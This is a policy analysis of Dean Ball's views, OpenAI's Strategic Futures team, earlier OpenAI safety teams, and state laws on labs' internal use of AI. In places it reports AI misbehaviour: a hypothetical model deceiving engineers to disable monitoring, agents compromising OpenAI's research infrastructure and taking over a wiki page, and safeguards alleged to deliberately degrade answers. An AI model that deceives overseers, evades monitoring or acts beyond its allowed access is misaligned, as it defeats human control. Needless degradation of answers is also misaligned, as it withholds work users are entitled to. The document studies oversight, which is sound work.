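Ball wanted to prevent monopoly mainly by spreading AI widely. If every bank, university and industry relied on it, they would all have a reason to resist government seizure. He was lukewarm about publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, although this is the most direct way to spread a model because it lets anyone run and modify it.

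Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he was a "spiritual supporter of open source" but found the economics and the national security realities "pretty rough". Training a leading model is very expensive, and a company that gives the model away has fewer ways to earn the money back. He expected open models to lag behind closed ones for a time but do well in the long run, and he hoped the big American labs would stay involved. He was more enthusiastic about open models for robots and other physical devices, because a lawnmower manufacturer won't train its own advanced robotics model and he saw no comparable security threat.

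Open-model supporters can reply that Ball's other policies would make the economics worse. A reader of *Before Leviathan Wakes* argued that rules on catastrophic risk serve companies such as Anthropic because they effectively ban open models. That overstates the effect of rules that only require developers to publish safety plans. The criticism fits certification better, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that strangers are running on their own machines. Security officials would conclude from the same limitation that the most dangerous models should stay closed. Ball had no detailed answer to either side, and his forecasts in this area were unreliable. He had predicted that the Chinese company DeepSeek would stop opening its top model by the end of March 2026, but it didn't stop.

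### The essay of 26 June

Ball published *What Should Be Done* on Hyperdimensional and through the Foundation for American Innovation eight days after he announced his new job and ten days before he started. In a note at the top, he wrote that nothing in it was an official or unofficial view of OpenAI. About half of the essay's 35 numbered points describe what had gone wrong and are not recommendations.

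He first argued that voluntary testing had become licensing in practice. Without a standard for judging models, he reasoned, officials would always find it safest to refuse a release. He doubted that a good standard would come soon, because the administration had fired the new head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, within days of hiring him, and the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Meanwhile, labs earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, and investors were building data centres on the assumption that American companies could sell AI worldwide.

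The charge fairly described late June, when OpenAI had agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had predicted this when the order came out, on the grounds that no sensible lab would refuse to take part. But Ball's best-known example was weaker evidence than he suggested. Officials had used export controls, not the testing order, against Fable 5, and he had told The Cognitive Revolution a few days earlier that he didn't think they were announcing a general policy. They had just chosen the tool most likely to get the model off the market.

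His main recommendation was that independent organisations should audit the labs. He had been developing the idea since late 2024, after SB 1047 was vetoed. He called these auditors private governance bodies, while Fathom, an organisation he was affiliated with, calls them independent verification organisations. They would start with the safety plans that labs already publish, check whether the labs follow them, and examine how the labs govern their internal use of AI. A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would license the auditors. There could be several auditors, each specialising in a risk such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

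Ball gave three reasons for keeping this work outside government. Auditors need highly paid experts and large amounts of computing power at short notice, which agencies struggle to provide. Auditors will also have to invent new methods, perhaps including continuous audits by AI. And foreign governments might trust a private body more than an American agency, which could spare the labs duplicate regulation in places such as the European Union.

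He was flexible about enforcement. Congress could require the largest labs to hold a certificate, or the government could buy only from labs that had one. It could also offer certified labs a safe harbour, meaning some protection from lawsuits. This last idea fits awkwardly with his argument in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that lawsuits do too little to deter a company from causing a catastrophe, since a safe harbour would weaken that deterrent further. It could still be worthwhile if the audits were good enough to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would.

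Another major recommendation was to regulate each lab as a whole instead of each model. Ball had already made this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), written before he entered the White House. Labs produce many models, and future ones may change daily or differ for every user. Some dangers come from models that a lab uses only internally. An ability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in a year, so a legal threshold based on a model's size soon goes out of date.

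The last point also counts against Ball's own approach. If dangerous abilities quickly become cheap, smaller companies will soon have them too, and rules that cover only the biggest labs won't apply to those companies.

Ball also wanted security agencies to focus on what only they can do, such as helping labs resist foreign hackers. The rest of the government could then put its limited resources into fixing software flaws in critical infrastructure and into biosecurity measures like screening synthetic DNA orders and detecting outbreaks earlier.

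Ball anticipated the objection that auditors would only be checking labs against rules the labs had written themselves. He replied that nobody yet knows how to write excellent safety rules, that the labs are best placed to try, and that the rules would improve with experience. Auditors working inside several labs might eventually agree on best practices, and either they or a government agency could then write a common standard. This is a reasonable starting point, but a lab with a vague safety plan would have an easier audit than one with a strict plan, so the system could reward vague plans in its early years.

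Khan suggests using a government team instead. It could assess all the frontier labs, since there are only about five, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The pay problem Ball raised is also easier to fix than he implied, because Congress can exempt an agency from normal hiring rules. OpenAI had asked Congress to do this for CAISI earlier in the month. Ball's argument about foreign trust is harder to answer, and it had become more persuasive after the export controls.

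### How his views compared with OpenAI's

OpenAI set out its own positions in its *Public policy agenda* (2026), dated 3 June. Its blueprint for Congress from a day earlier, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), gives more detail on frontier models.

| Issue | Ball | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier safety | Make them federal law | Make them federal law, then override state laws on the same risks |
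| Outside checks on labs | Private auditors with government licences | Private assessors with CAISI certificates |
| Government tests before release | A role for security agencies, but not as regulators | Compulsory CAISI tests for the most capable models |
| Lawsuits | Possible safe harbour for certified labs | No blanket safe harbours |
| Jobs | No new taxes or regulations for now | Retraining, with portable benefits, tax changes and public wealth funds under consideration |
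| Deepfakes | Too many state laws already | Further legal protections |
| Teenagers' safety | No proposals in these essays | Age checks, parental controls and independent audits |
| Open-weight models | Support in principle | No position |
| Government monopoly of AI | His greatest fear | No position |

Ball and OpenAI were closest on the frontier safety rules that Ball cared about most. They differed less over government testing than it appears, because OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI recommend changes but not block a release, and a lab could release its model if the tests ran late. Khan notes that Anthropic's plan, published the same month, would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

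Ball and OpenAI disagreed more about which state laws were the problem. OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, the area where Ball thought the states had done best. It wanted states to keep experimenting in other areas, such as protecting young people, and it supported new rules on deepfakes, where Ball saw a confusing patchwork of state laws. Both positions are compatible with a single federal safety law, but they would lead to different bills.

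OpenAI and Ball also differed over the testing order. OpenAI called it "an important step forward" on the day Trump signed it, while Ball criticised it at once. The gap had narrowed before he arrived, because by the end of the month OpenAI was objecting to the restrictions on its own model. They still disagreed about who should be in charge. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, while Ball had warned in *Clawed* against assuming that democratic control means government control.

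Ball's views on jobs were probably the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's. He was open to giving households a share in AI companies, but not to giving the government one, and he opposed new taxes or regulations for a problem he thought nobody could yet see. OpenAI was already considering tax reform and public wealth funds, and the labour market was one of the subjects he had agreed to work on.

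## What is Strategic Futures for, and where does it sit inside OpenAI?

When Ball announced the team in June 2026, he listed four subjects for it: jobs, catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, and relations between the AI labs, governments (particularly the federal government) and society. He expected the team to work on them in public, for instance by proposing legislation, and to help shape OpenAI's internal governance.

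Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better AI systems, and OpenAI had published target dates for it. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ball for The Cognitive Revolution, said they were September 2026 for an AI "research intern" and March 2028 for a fully autonomous AI researcher. Ball expected progress to continue without a sudden leap, because developers had been using models to improve other models since at least GPT-4. But he thought even a 10 or 20% chance of such a leap was high enough for labs to start planning.

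The public and internal work could overlap here. Inside OpenAI, Ball wanted to settle in advance which signs of a leap should trigger a response, what the response would be and when to go to the government. One possible response is for several labs to slow down together. Ball was sceptical of slowdowns but wanted to keep the option open. Because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, he liked the idea of a public letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to treat coordination for a few narrowly defined safety reasons as a cartel. Without a promise like that, a lab's lawyers might not approve the internal plan.

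Ball also expected part of his job to be getting the company to follow its own plans. From outside, he had the impression that people in the labs weren't sure they had a plan for recursive self-improvement, or that they would stick to one if they did. When Labenz remarked that the labs' record on governance plans was "not amazing", Ball cited an argument from the head of AGI safety at Google DeepMind that labs should make serious plans but avoid hard commitments while so much is uncertain. That position is reasonable, but it makes Ball's task harder, because it is more difficult to hold a company to a plan it may revise at any time than to a commitment.

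On 20 August, about six weeks after Ball started, the team launched a blog. Its first post, Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), set the team one overarching question, which is how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI becomes transformative. He wrote that the team was founded on the idea that concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious category of AI risk. In June he had not listed concentration of power separately, although it fits under relations between labs, governments and society.

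The post does not cover the team's advice to OpenAI on the company's own decisions. Ball may well have been doing that work all along, since a public blog is an unlikely place to describe confidential advice. The fullest public account of the internal half of his job is therefore still the one he gave before he started. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the team's output to match that of the country's most interesting think tanks. Outsiders will find it much easier to judge the team's publications than its success inside the company.

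### The teams around it

Ball reports to Kwon, who is below Altman and the board. Strategic Futures is therefore a staff team under one executive, and Ball's announcement gives it no authority over the teams it works with.

Ball expected to spend a very large part of his time with OpenAI's technical staff, learning what the next models would be able to do. The Preparedness team assesses whether models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so its findings matter to anyone writing policy on catastrophic risk. The legal team would have to advise on proposals such as coordinating with competitors. He also listed policy staff from a National Security team. He did not describe its work, but the name suggests it handles questions involving the military and the intelligence agencies.

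Ball's team is easiest to confuse with Global Affairs, which Chris Lehane runs. Ball described Global Affairs as a traditional policy and lobbying operation that has to react to proposals from all 50 states, the federal government and the rest of the world. Strategic Futures would forecast what OpenAI was likely to face six to twelve months ahead and develop policies before legislators asked for them. It would also use those forecasts to shape the company's current positions.

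To illustrate the difference, he said that in June 2025 people in AI policy were barely discussing children's safety or data centres' use of electricity and water, and the best model was OpenAI's o3. A team absorbed in that month's bills would have had little time to prepare for these subjects, which were about to become major political issues. This is a persuasive argument for having some people who don't work on current legislation, but it doesn't show that they can forecast well. Ball thought he had been roughly right about the arrival of dangerous cyber capabilities, but he admitted that the popularity of coding agents had surprised him.

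The division of labour is also less clear than he made it sound, because Global Affairs does long-range work too. In April 2026 it published a set of policy ideas for the move towards superintelligence, arguing that incremental changes would not be enough. A June update to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports more than 400 responses. On 17 August, three days before Ball launched his blog, Global Affairs announced grants to 14 outside projects to test and build on those ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects concern economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI, which are close to the questions about work and society in Ball's remit, and Global Affairs also used the name "Intelligence Age" first.

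Some overlap is probably useful, since two teams may catch mistakes that one would miss, but it becomes a problem if they reach different conclusions. For example, Strategic Futures might decide that Congress should leave state safety laws in place until a federal system is running, while Global Affairs is lobbying to override them. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who would resolve such a disagreement. Global Affairs would start with an advantage, because its staff talk to legislators every day and Ball's team could do little to change what they say without support from senior executives.

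### The MAC

An internal body that Ball called the MAC may be one place to settle such a disagreement. He told The Cognitive Revolution that part of his job would be to sit on this "mission advisory" council or committee; he had forgotten which it was. He didn't think OpenAI had announced this.

Ball says the MAC consists of researchers, Global Affairs staff and a wide range of others from across the company, who together make decisions about policy and some internal governance matters. When Labenz asked how he understood his duty to OpenAI's mission, Ball cited the MAC as evidence that people there take the mission seriously.

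Ball gave this description as an outsider in June, before his first day, and he stressed several times in the same interview that he had not yet seen the company's internal plans. He did not name any members or say who chairs the body, how often it meets, how it makes decisions or whether Altman can overrule it. His description also does not quite match the body's name, because an advisory body normally makes recommendations and leaves the decisions to someone else. Perhaps the MAC decides minor questions and advises on major ones, or perhaps executives nearly always accept its advice, so its members think of it as deciding.

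Nothing OpenAI or Ball has published appears to give Strategic Futures a vote or a veto. Ball wrote of "shaping" policy and working in "close collaboration" with other teams, and Kwon said in a statement to Axios that he wanted Ball to test and shape the company's thinking. If the MAC takes votes, Ball presumably has one, as one of many members. OpenAI could reject every argument he makes there without breaking a promise to him.

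Ball is used to working without formal authority, as he did in the White House. But on the AI Action Plan he had a presidential deadline and control of the draft, advantages he may lack at OpenAI. A comparable assignment at OpenAI would be writing the company's policy on recursive self-improvement or its rules for using new models internally. Ball hoped to help shape such decisions, but neither he nor Kwon said he would write the documents.

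### Who works there

Ball described Strategic Futures as a "small, high-agency team" and a "boutique operation". He wanted people from a mix of disciplines and did not require applicants to know machine learning or AI policy. In August he still called the team small, but did not say how many people were on it. He seems to be its only publicly named member. OpenAI still gave his title as Head of Strategic Futures when it published his Harvard lecture on 18 November.

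Counting every contributor to the blog as a member of the team would probably overestimate the team's size, even though Ball introduced the blog as the team's own. OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* page listed three posts by the end of October, and at least one, *The future of the firm*, came from people who may work elsewhere in the company. In it, Asirvatham and Mokski mentioned managing their own teams at OpenAI and described the blog as a platform for "independent voices", but they did not say that they belonged to Strategic Futures.

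The lack of names matters because the team's job is so broad. A handful of people could write good essays on all four subjects. It is much less plausible that they could also follow the company's research closely enough to advise on each important internal decision, unless other teams do most of the technical work.

### What happened to earlier teams

OpenAI has set up several teams to prepare for much more capable AI, and since 2024 it has closed three whose work overlapped with Ball's responsibilities.

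The most ambitious was Superalignment. OpenAI created it in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left within hours of each other in May 2024, which raised fears that OpenAI was weakening its safety work, as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team the same week, after about ten months, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. But Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

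AGI Readiness is a closer precedent for Ball's team because it mainly gave policy advice. It studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. It is unclear exactly when the team began, but it ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Lovely described him in *Original reporting* as one of the last of the company's old guard on AI safety.

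Brundage wrote in a farewell essay that he was leaving because he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI, wanted to be less biased, and found the company's limits on what he could publish too restrictive. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. The team's members moved to other groups, and Brundage arranged for some of its projects to go to a new team, Mission Alignment.

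Altman announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its head. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* described the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission. By the time the story appeared in February 2026, about 16 months after the announcement, OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. The company attributed the change to routine reorganisation, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, and Achiam became "chief futurist".

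Journalists disagreed about whether Mission Alignment had been a safety team. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, wrote for TechCrunch that it had worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The site Ftrain quotes a different version of the same story, in which the team's job was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and its employees. Data Phoenix described a mixture of both, including checks that the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission. By any of these descriptions, closing the seven-person team changed OpenAI's safety research much less than dissolving Superalignment had.

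These cases give some reason to doubt that Strategic Futures will last. If it lasted only as long as Superalignment, it would close around May 2027, and if it matched Mission Alignment, around November 2027. It also depends heavily on one person, and Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed because their leaders left. Ball has one protection that Brundage lacked, because he negotiated the freedom to publish before he joined. Leike's complaint about computing power is less relevant to a small policy team, which needs access to people and information far more than chips.

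But three teams are too few for a reliable forecast, and they are on this list because they closed. The Preparedness team, which OpenAI created in 2023, has lasted longer than any team whose dates are clear. It was still operating when Ball wrote his announcement, even though Lovely had reported in April 2025 that the company's top official for catastrophic risk had abruptly stepped down. The team has probably lasted because OpenAI needs somebody to assess its models before releasing them, whoever is in charge. Strategic Futures has no comparable task that the company would have to reassign if Ball left.

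The comparison is even less informative about influence, because a company can close a team after adopting most of its ideas or keep one for years and ignore it. OpenAI gave similar explanations for ending Superalignment and Mission Alignment, and in neither did it say which of the team's recommendations it had accepted. Leike's remarks are better evidence because he was there and was criticising a former employer in public, but they concern a research team in 2024 under different circumstances.

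### The departures of 2026

Achiam did not stay long as chief futurist. In early July, the same week Ball started, he announced that he would leave on the 24th after nearly nine years at OpenAI. According to 秦's report for the Chinese news outlet The Paper, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (2026), he gave no particular reason, but said that he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that people could now work for the mission outside a frontier lab as well. He was known inside the company as a strong defender of its original focus on safety, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED story. OpenAI had not named a successor.

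Achiam's work had a lot in common with Ball's. According to Techyes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that he tried to think about AI's side-effects on society, the economy, and national and international security. He also worked with Lehane on regulation, and Global Affairs presented him to the public in OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. In it, he and his co-authors considered whether countries that adopted AI faster could gain a decisive advantage over others. At an OpenAI forum event hosted by a member of Global Affairs, he argued for broad access to AI so that its benefits would not become concentrated, a theme that Ball took up in August.

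Some observers concluded that OpenAI had replaced Achiam with Ball. 徐 (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, described a safety idealist giving way to a Washington operator. The article also reported that Achiam had lost a veto over the business when he became chief futurist, but it attributed this only to unnamed Silicon Valley analysts, which is weak evidence about powers inside the company. The timing is suggestive at most, since OpenAI announced Ball's job almost three weeks before Achiam announced his departure, and had approached Ball earlier still. The overlap in subject matter is better evidence that Ball's team has taken over some of Achiam's role, whether or not anyone planned it.

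Several other people responsible for safety or ethics left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), published on 14 August, listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams and left in July; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. OpenAI was also replacing its revenue chief that month, so the turnover went beyond safety. But the safety departures make Ball's job harder, because a new adviser without formal power needs experienced allies who know how the company makes decisions.

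## What can a lab decide about its own AI before release, and who checks it?

A lab can use a new model for months before any customer does. Its researchers may have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The lab decides how many copies to run, which of its systems they can access, how closely to monitor them and whether to keep using them after something goes wrong. Outsiders learn about these decisions only if the lab chooses to tell them or the law requires it to.

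Ball thinks most people underrate internal governance partly because they expect regulation to take care of such things. He told The Cognitive Revolution that government rules all take effect when a company releases a model to the public, but many of the most important choices come earlier. Some of those choices can rest on measurement, but he expected others to be gut calls, and he wanted to help make them alongside researchers and executives.

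He also thought the wait between internal use and release might grow. Labs worry about how regulators will react to a powerful product, about security, and about having enough computing power to serve customers. Each of these is a reason to delay releasing a model, but a lab can keep using it in the meantime. If Ball is right, rules that apply only at release could make matters worse by giving a lab one more reason to keep its best model in house.

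### What the laws require before release

Ball's description of the law in June 2026 was too sweeping. California's SB 53 had been in force since 1 January (Goodwin, 2025), and several of its duties are unrelated to release. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places these duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

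Such a company must publish a safety framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, whether or not the public can use the model. The law also protects employees who assess such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

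California regulates internal deployment, but the lab still makes nearly all the decisions. The law doesn't define "extensively" or set a minimum level of caution for the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a lab's failure to follow its own framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. The quarterly summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, and the law gives the office that receives them no power to stop a lab from using a model.

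"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have caused it by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A model that makes AI research go five times faster doesn't count as a catastrophic risk unless it makes one of these outcomes foreseeable, and in practice the lab will judge that.

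New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same size thresholds as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Assembly's version of the amendment that rewrote the act, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's provisions on internal use almost word for word but cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state, even privately, without a current disclosure statement.

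That last rule applies long before release, though the statement mostly covers who owns the company and whom officials should contact. Regulators can require further information on the form, so in principle they could ask about unreleased models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains a similar disclosure rule from the same date and adds a much stronger check. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it complies with the act's safety framework requirements, including those on internal use. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies there must describe how they use outside assessors, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment", but they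 decide how much outside scrutiny to have.

Illinois auditors will be entitled to see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The lab must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But auditors check compliance, so a lab could make a reckless decision about an internal model and still pass if its framework allowed it.

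Ball's description fits the federal testing system much better. The voluntary access period comes just before a release to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, so a lab that never releases a model never reaches that stage. Pillsbury noted that developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered, which lets them involve officials sooner. The unpublished framework might include further requests.

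### An imaginary model, February to August 2027

Suppose a large lab with staff in all three states starts using a new frontier model internally on 1 February 2027 and releases it to the public on 2 August. The lab sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. On 10 May its engineers discover that copies of the model have deceived them to disable monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

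The Illinois act sets no separate start date for summaries, incident reports and transparency reports, so their start date in the table, 1 January 2027, is an assumption based on when the disclosure rule begins.

| Date | Event | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois rules begin | File disclosure statements in both states; publish a safety framework in New York, as in California |
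| 1 February | Staff start using the model | Follow its own framework; no government needs to be told |
| 31 March | Quarter ends | Send any internal-use risk summaries to the three state agencies |
| 10 May | Engineers discover the deception | Alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 13 May | 72 hours after discovery | Report the incident to New York and Illinois by now |
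| 25 May | 15 days after discovery | Report the incident to California by now |
| 30 June | Quarter ends | Send the next summaries |
| 3 July | 30 days before release | Nothing compulsory; federal officials may get access if the model is covered and the lab agrees |
| 2 August | Public release | Publish a transparency report that summarises risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| During 2028 | Illinois audits begin | Publish a framework under Illinois law and hire an independent auditor |

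Three state agencies know about the deception by late May, but none of these laws requires the lab to switch the model off unless its own framework does. The public first reads about the model on 2 August, by which time it may have spent six months helping to build its successor. No law requires an independent expert to examine the model during those months, and the first mandatory audit comes the following year.

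A limited launch would make the transparency report due sooner. All three states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the lab gave the model to a few companies on 1 July for use in their own work, the report would be due then. In June, RANE described a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations, which probably counted as a deployment in California.

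The incident in the example is unusually clear. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole an unreleased model and nobody was killed or injured, the lab would not have to report the theft to any state. At an event about recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into internal deployments. The state laws already provide part of this, but their definition of an incident leaves a serious gap, and they do little to help officials investigate.

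### How far OpenAI has automated its research

OpenAI is using its models internally in the way that worries people. In an October 2025 livestream quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

OpenAI reached the first goal on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defined the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. It also reported strong progress towards the second goal. Fortune (2026) described the full researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which is a much bigger change than making an intern faster.

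By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, so a day spent on a dead end counts the same as a day that produces an important finding. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

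The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

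OpenAI was already facing hard decisions about internal models. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI linked the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

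On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. OpenAI presented these substantial restrictions as its own decisions.

Fortune reported that evidence had emerged just before the September post that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed this. It would be hard to call the takeover a critical safety incident under California law, since nothing suggests that anyone was hurt or that a catastrophe became more likely. But outsiders trying to judge how well a lab controls its agents would want to know about small failures like this.

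OpenAI wants the law to require more disclosure. It wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, with AI that reliably does what people intend, and that companies should have to track their progress publicly. None of the three state laws requires that. OpenAI said it would keep publishing such information, with allowances for security and trade secrets.

### How sudden could self-improvement be?

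Ball expects steady progress because he sees AI as a general-purpose technology. People can apply such a technology to almost anything, including itself, so he would have been surprised if AI did not help to improve AI. He noted that many benchmark charts bent upwards after reasoning models arrived. If automated research produced another bend like that, or one 30% bigger, he thought it would be impressive but not a "singularity", in which capabilities run away from human understanding and control. He admitted that this outcome would still be far more dramatic than almost everyone expected.

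Labenz was more worried. He called the labs' race towards recursive self-improvement probably the most objectionable thing happening in AI. He compared it to a phase change, after which events could become very strange and mistakes in the initial set-up could matter enormously. The researchers he had heard speak candidly seemed to share this intuition and weren't confident that it would go well.

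Ball relied on a rule of thumb that history always has more continuity than discontinuity. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the matter, because people chose the research questions and judged the answers at every earlier stage. A fully automated researcher could remove that limit on the pace of research, though other limits would remain, especially computing power and whichever tasks prove hardest to automate. OpenAI's figures from the summer don't settle the matter either, because people were still steering the agents and nobody had seen the process run without them.

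In practice, the two sides differ most about when to act. A 10% chance of a sudden leap is enough to justify planning, which takes little effort, but slowing down requires much greater sacrifices. Someone who thinks a leap is likely would want restrictions well before any warning sign, while Ball was sceptical of slowdowns and wanted labs to agree on triggers first.

He wanted those triggers to be as specific as possible but gave no examples, since he had not yet seen OpenAI's plans. Good triggers will be hard to choose. If OpenAI had picked the moment when its agents worked more hours than its people, it would have reached that trigger in the summer of 2026, even though its researchers were still in charge of the work.

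A better trigger might be the share of week-long research tasks that agents finish without help, which would measure how much a lab still depends on its people. But researchers eager to continue could lower that share by counting trivial corrections as help, so someone outside the research team would have to score the tasks.

A lab may also have very little time to react. OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June and more than three times as many by mid-August. That change took about eleven weeks at most. A state agency that receives summaries every three months might not learn of such a shift until it was over. Hours worked are a poor measure of capability, as the trigger example shows, but if capability rose as fast, a lab would have to rely on its own monitoring and on decisions it had already made.

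### Could labs slow down together?

A lab that slows down alone may fall behind, so Ball was interested in coordination and in a letter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that would reduce the antitrust risk. The letter would allow labs to slow down together for a few safety reasons, but it would not require them to.

The letter would also protect labs less than it appears to. The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, and its promise would not bind that department, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. A later commission could withdraw the promise. Labs would therefore need similar assurances from the Justice Department, and probably an act of Congress to protect them from private lawsuits.

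Ball worried that labs could form a cartel. He accused Anthropic of hurting the case for coordination by giving Fable 5 safeguards that, by his account, deliberately made its answers worse in the name of safety. He considered this a clear violation of consumer protection law and said it would be wildly anticompetitive for several labs to agree to do the same. He concluded that the FTC would have to define the permitted reasons very carefully.

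That may be harder than he suggested, because labs can also have selfish reasons to slow down. Training a new model is very expensive, and a joint pause would let the leading companies save money while they kept selling their existing models. If the pause also bound smaller rivals, it would keep them from catching up. Officials would struggle to distinguish such a pause from a sincere one, because most of the evidence about danger would come from the labs. It would help to set an expiry date, ban discussion of prices or existing products, and require the labs to show their evidence to an independent assessor.

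OpenAI's restrictions on Astra illustrate another problem, which is that researchers can move computing power from a restricted model to other models. In the week after the restrictions began, the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the amount they gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

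A pact that restricted one dangerous model might therefore slow progress very little. Labs could restrict total computing power instead, but that would also stop useful and harmless research and look more like a cartel. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what happens to restricted computing power.

### Outside assessors and limits on capability

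Most outside testing has taken place shortly before release. OpenAI says it has let independent organisations evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that evaluators tested GPT-5 for several abilities, including working alone, deceiving people and evading oversight. These tests can be valuable, but they come too late to govern internal use and don't always cover what the company releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that companies have no obligation to follow evaluators' advice.

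METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to checking internal deployment directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, run from 16 February to 16 March, that assessed the risk of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited step-by-step reasoning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October. The pilot was much closer to the independent verification Ball wanted than an ordinary pre-release test is, although it depended on the labs' consent.

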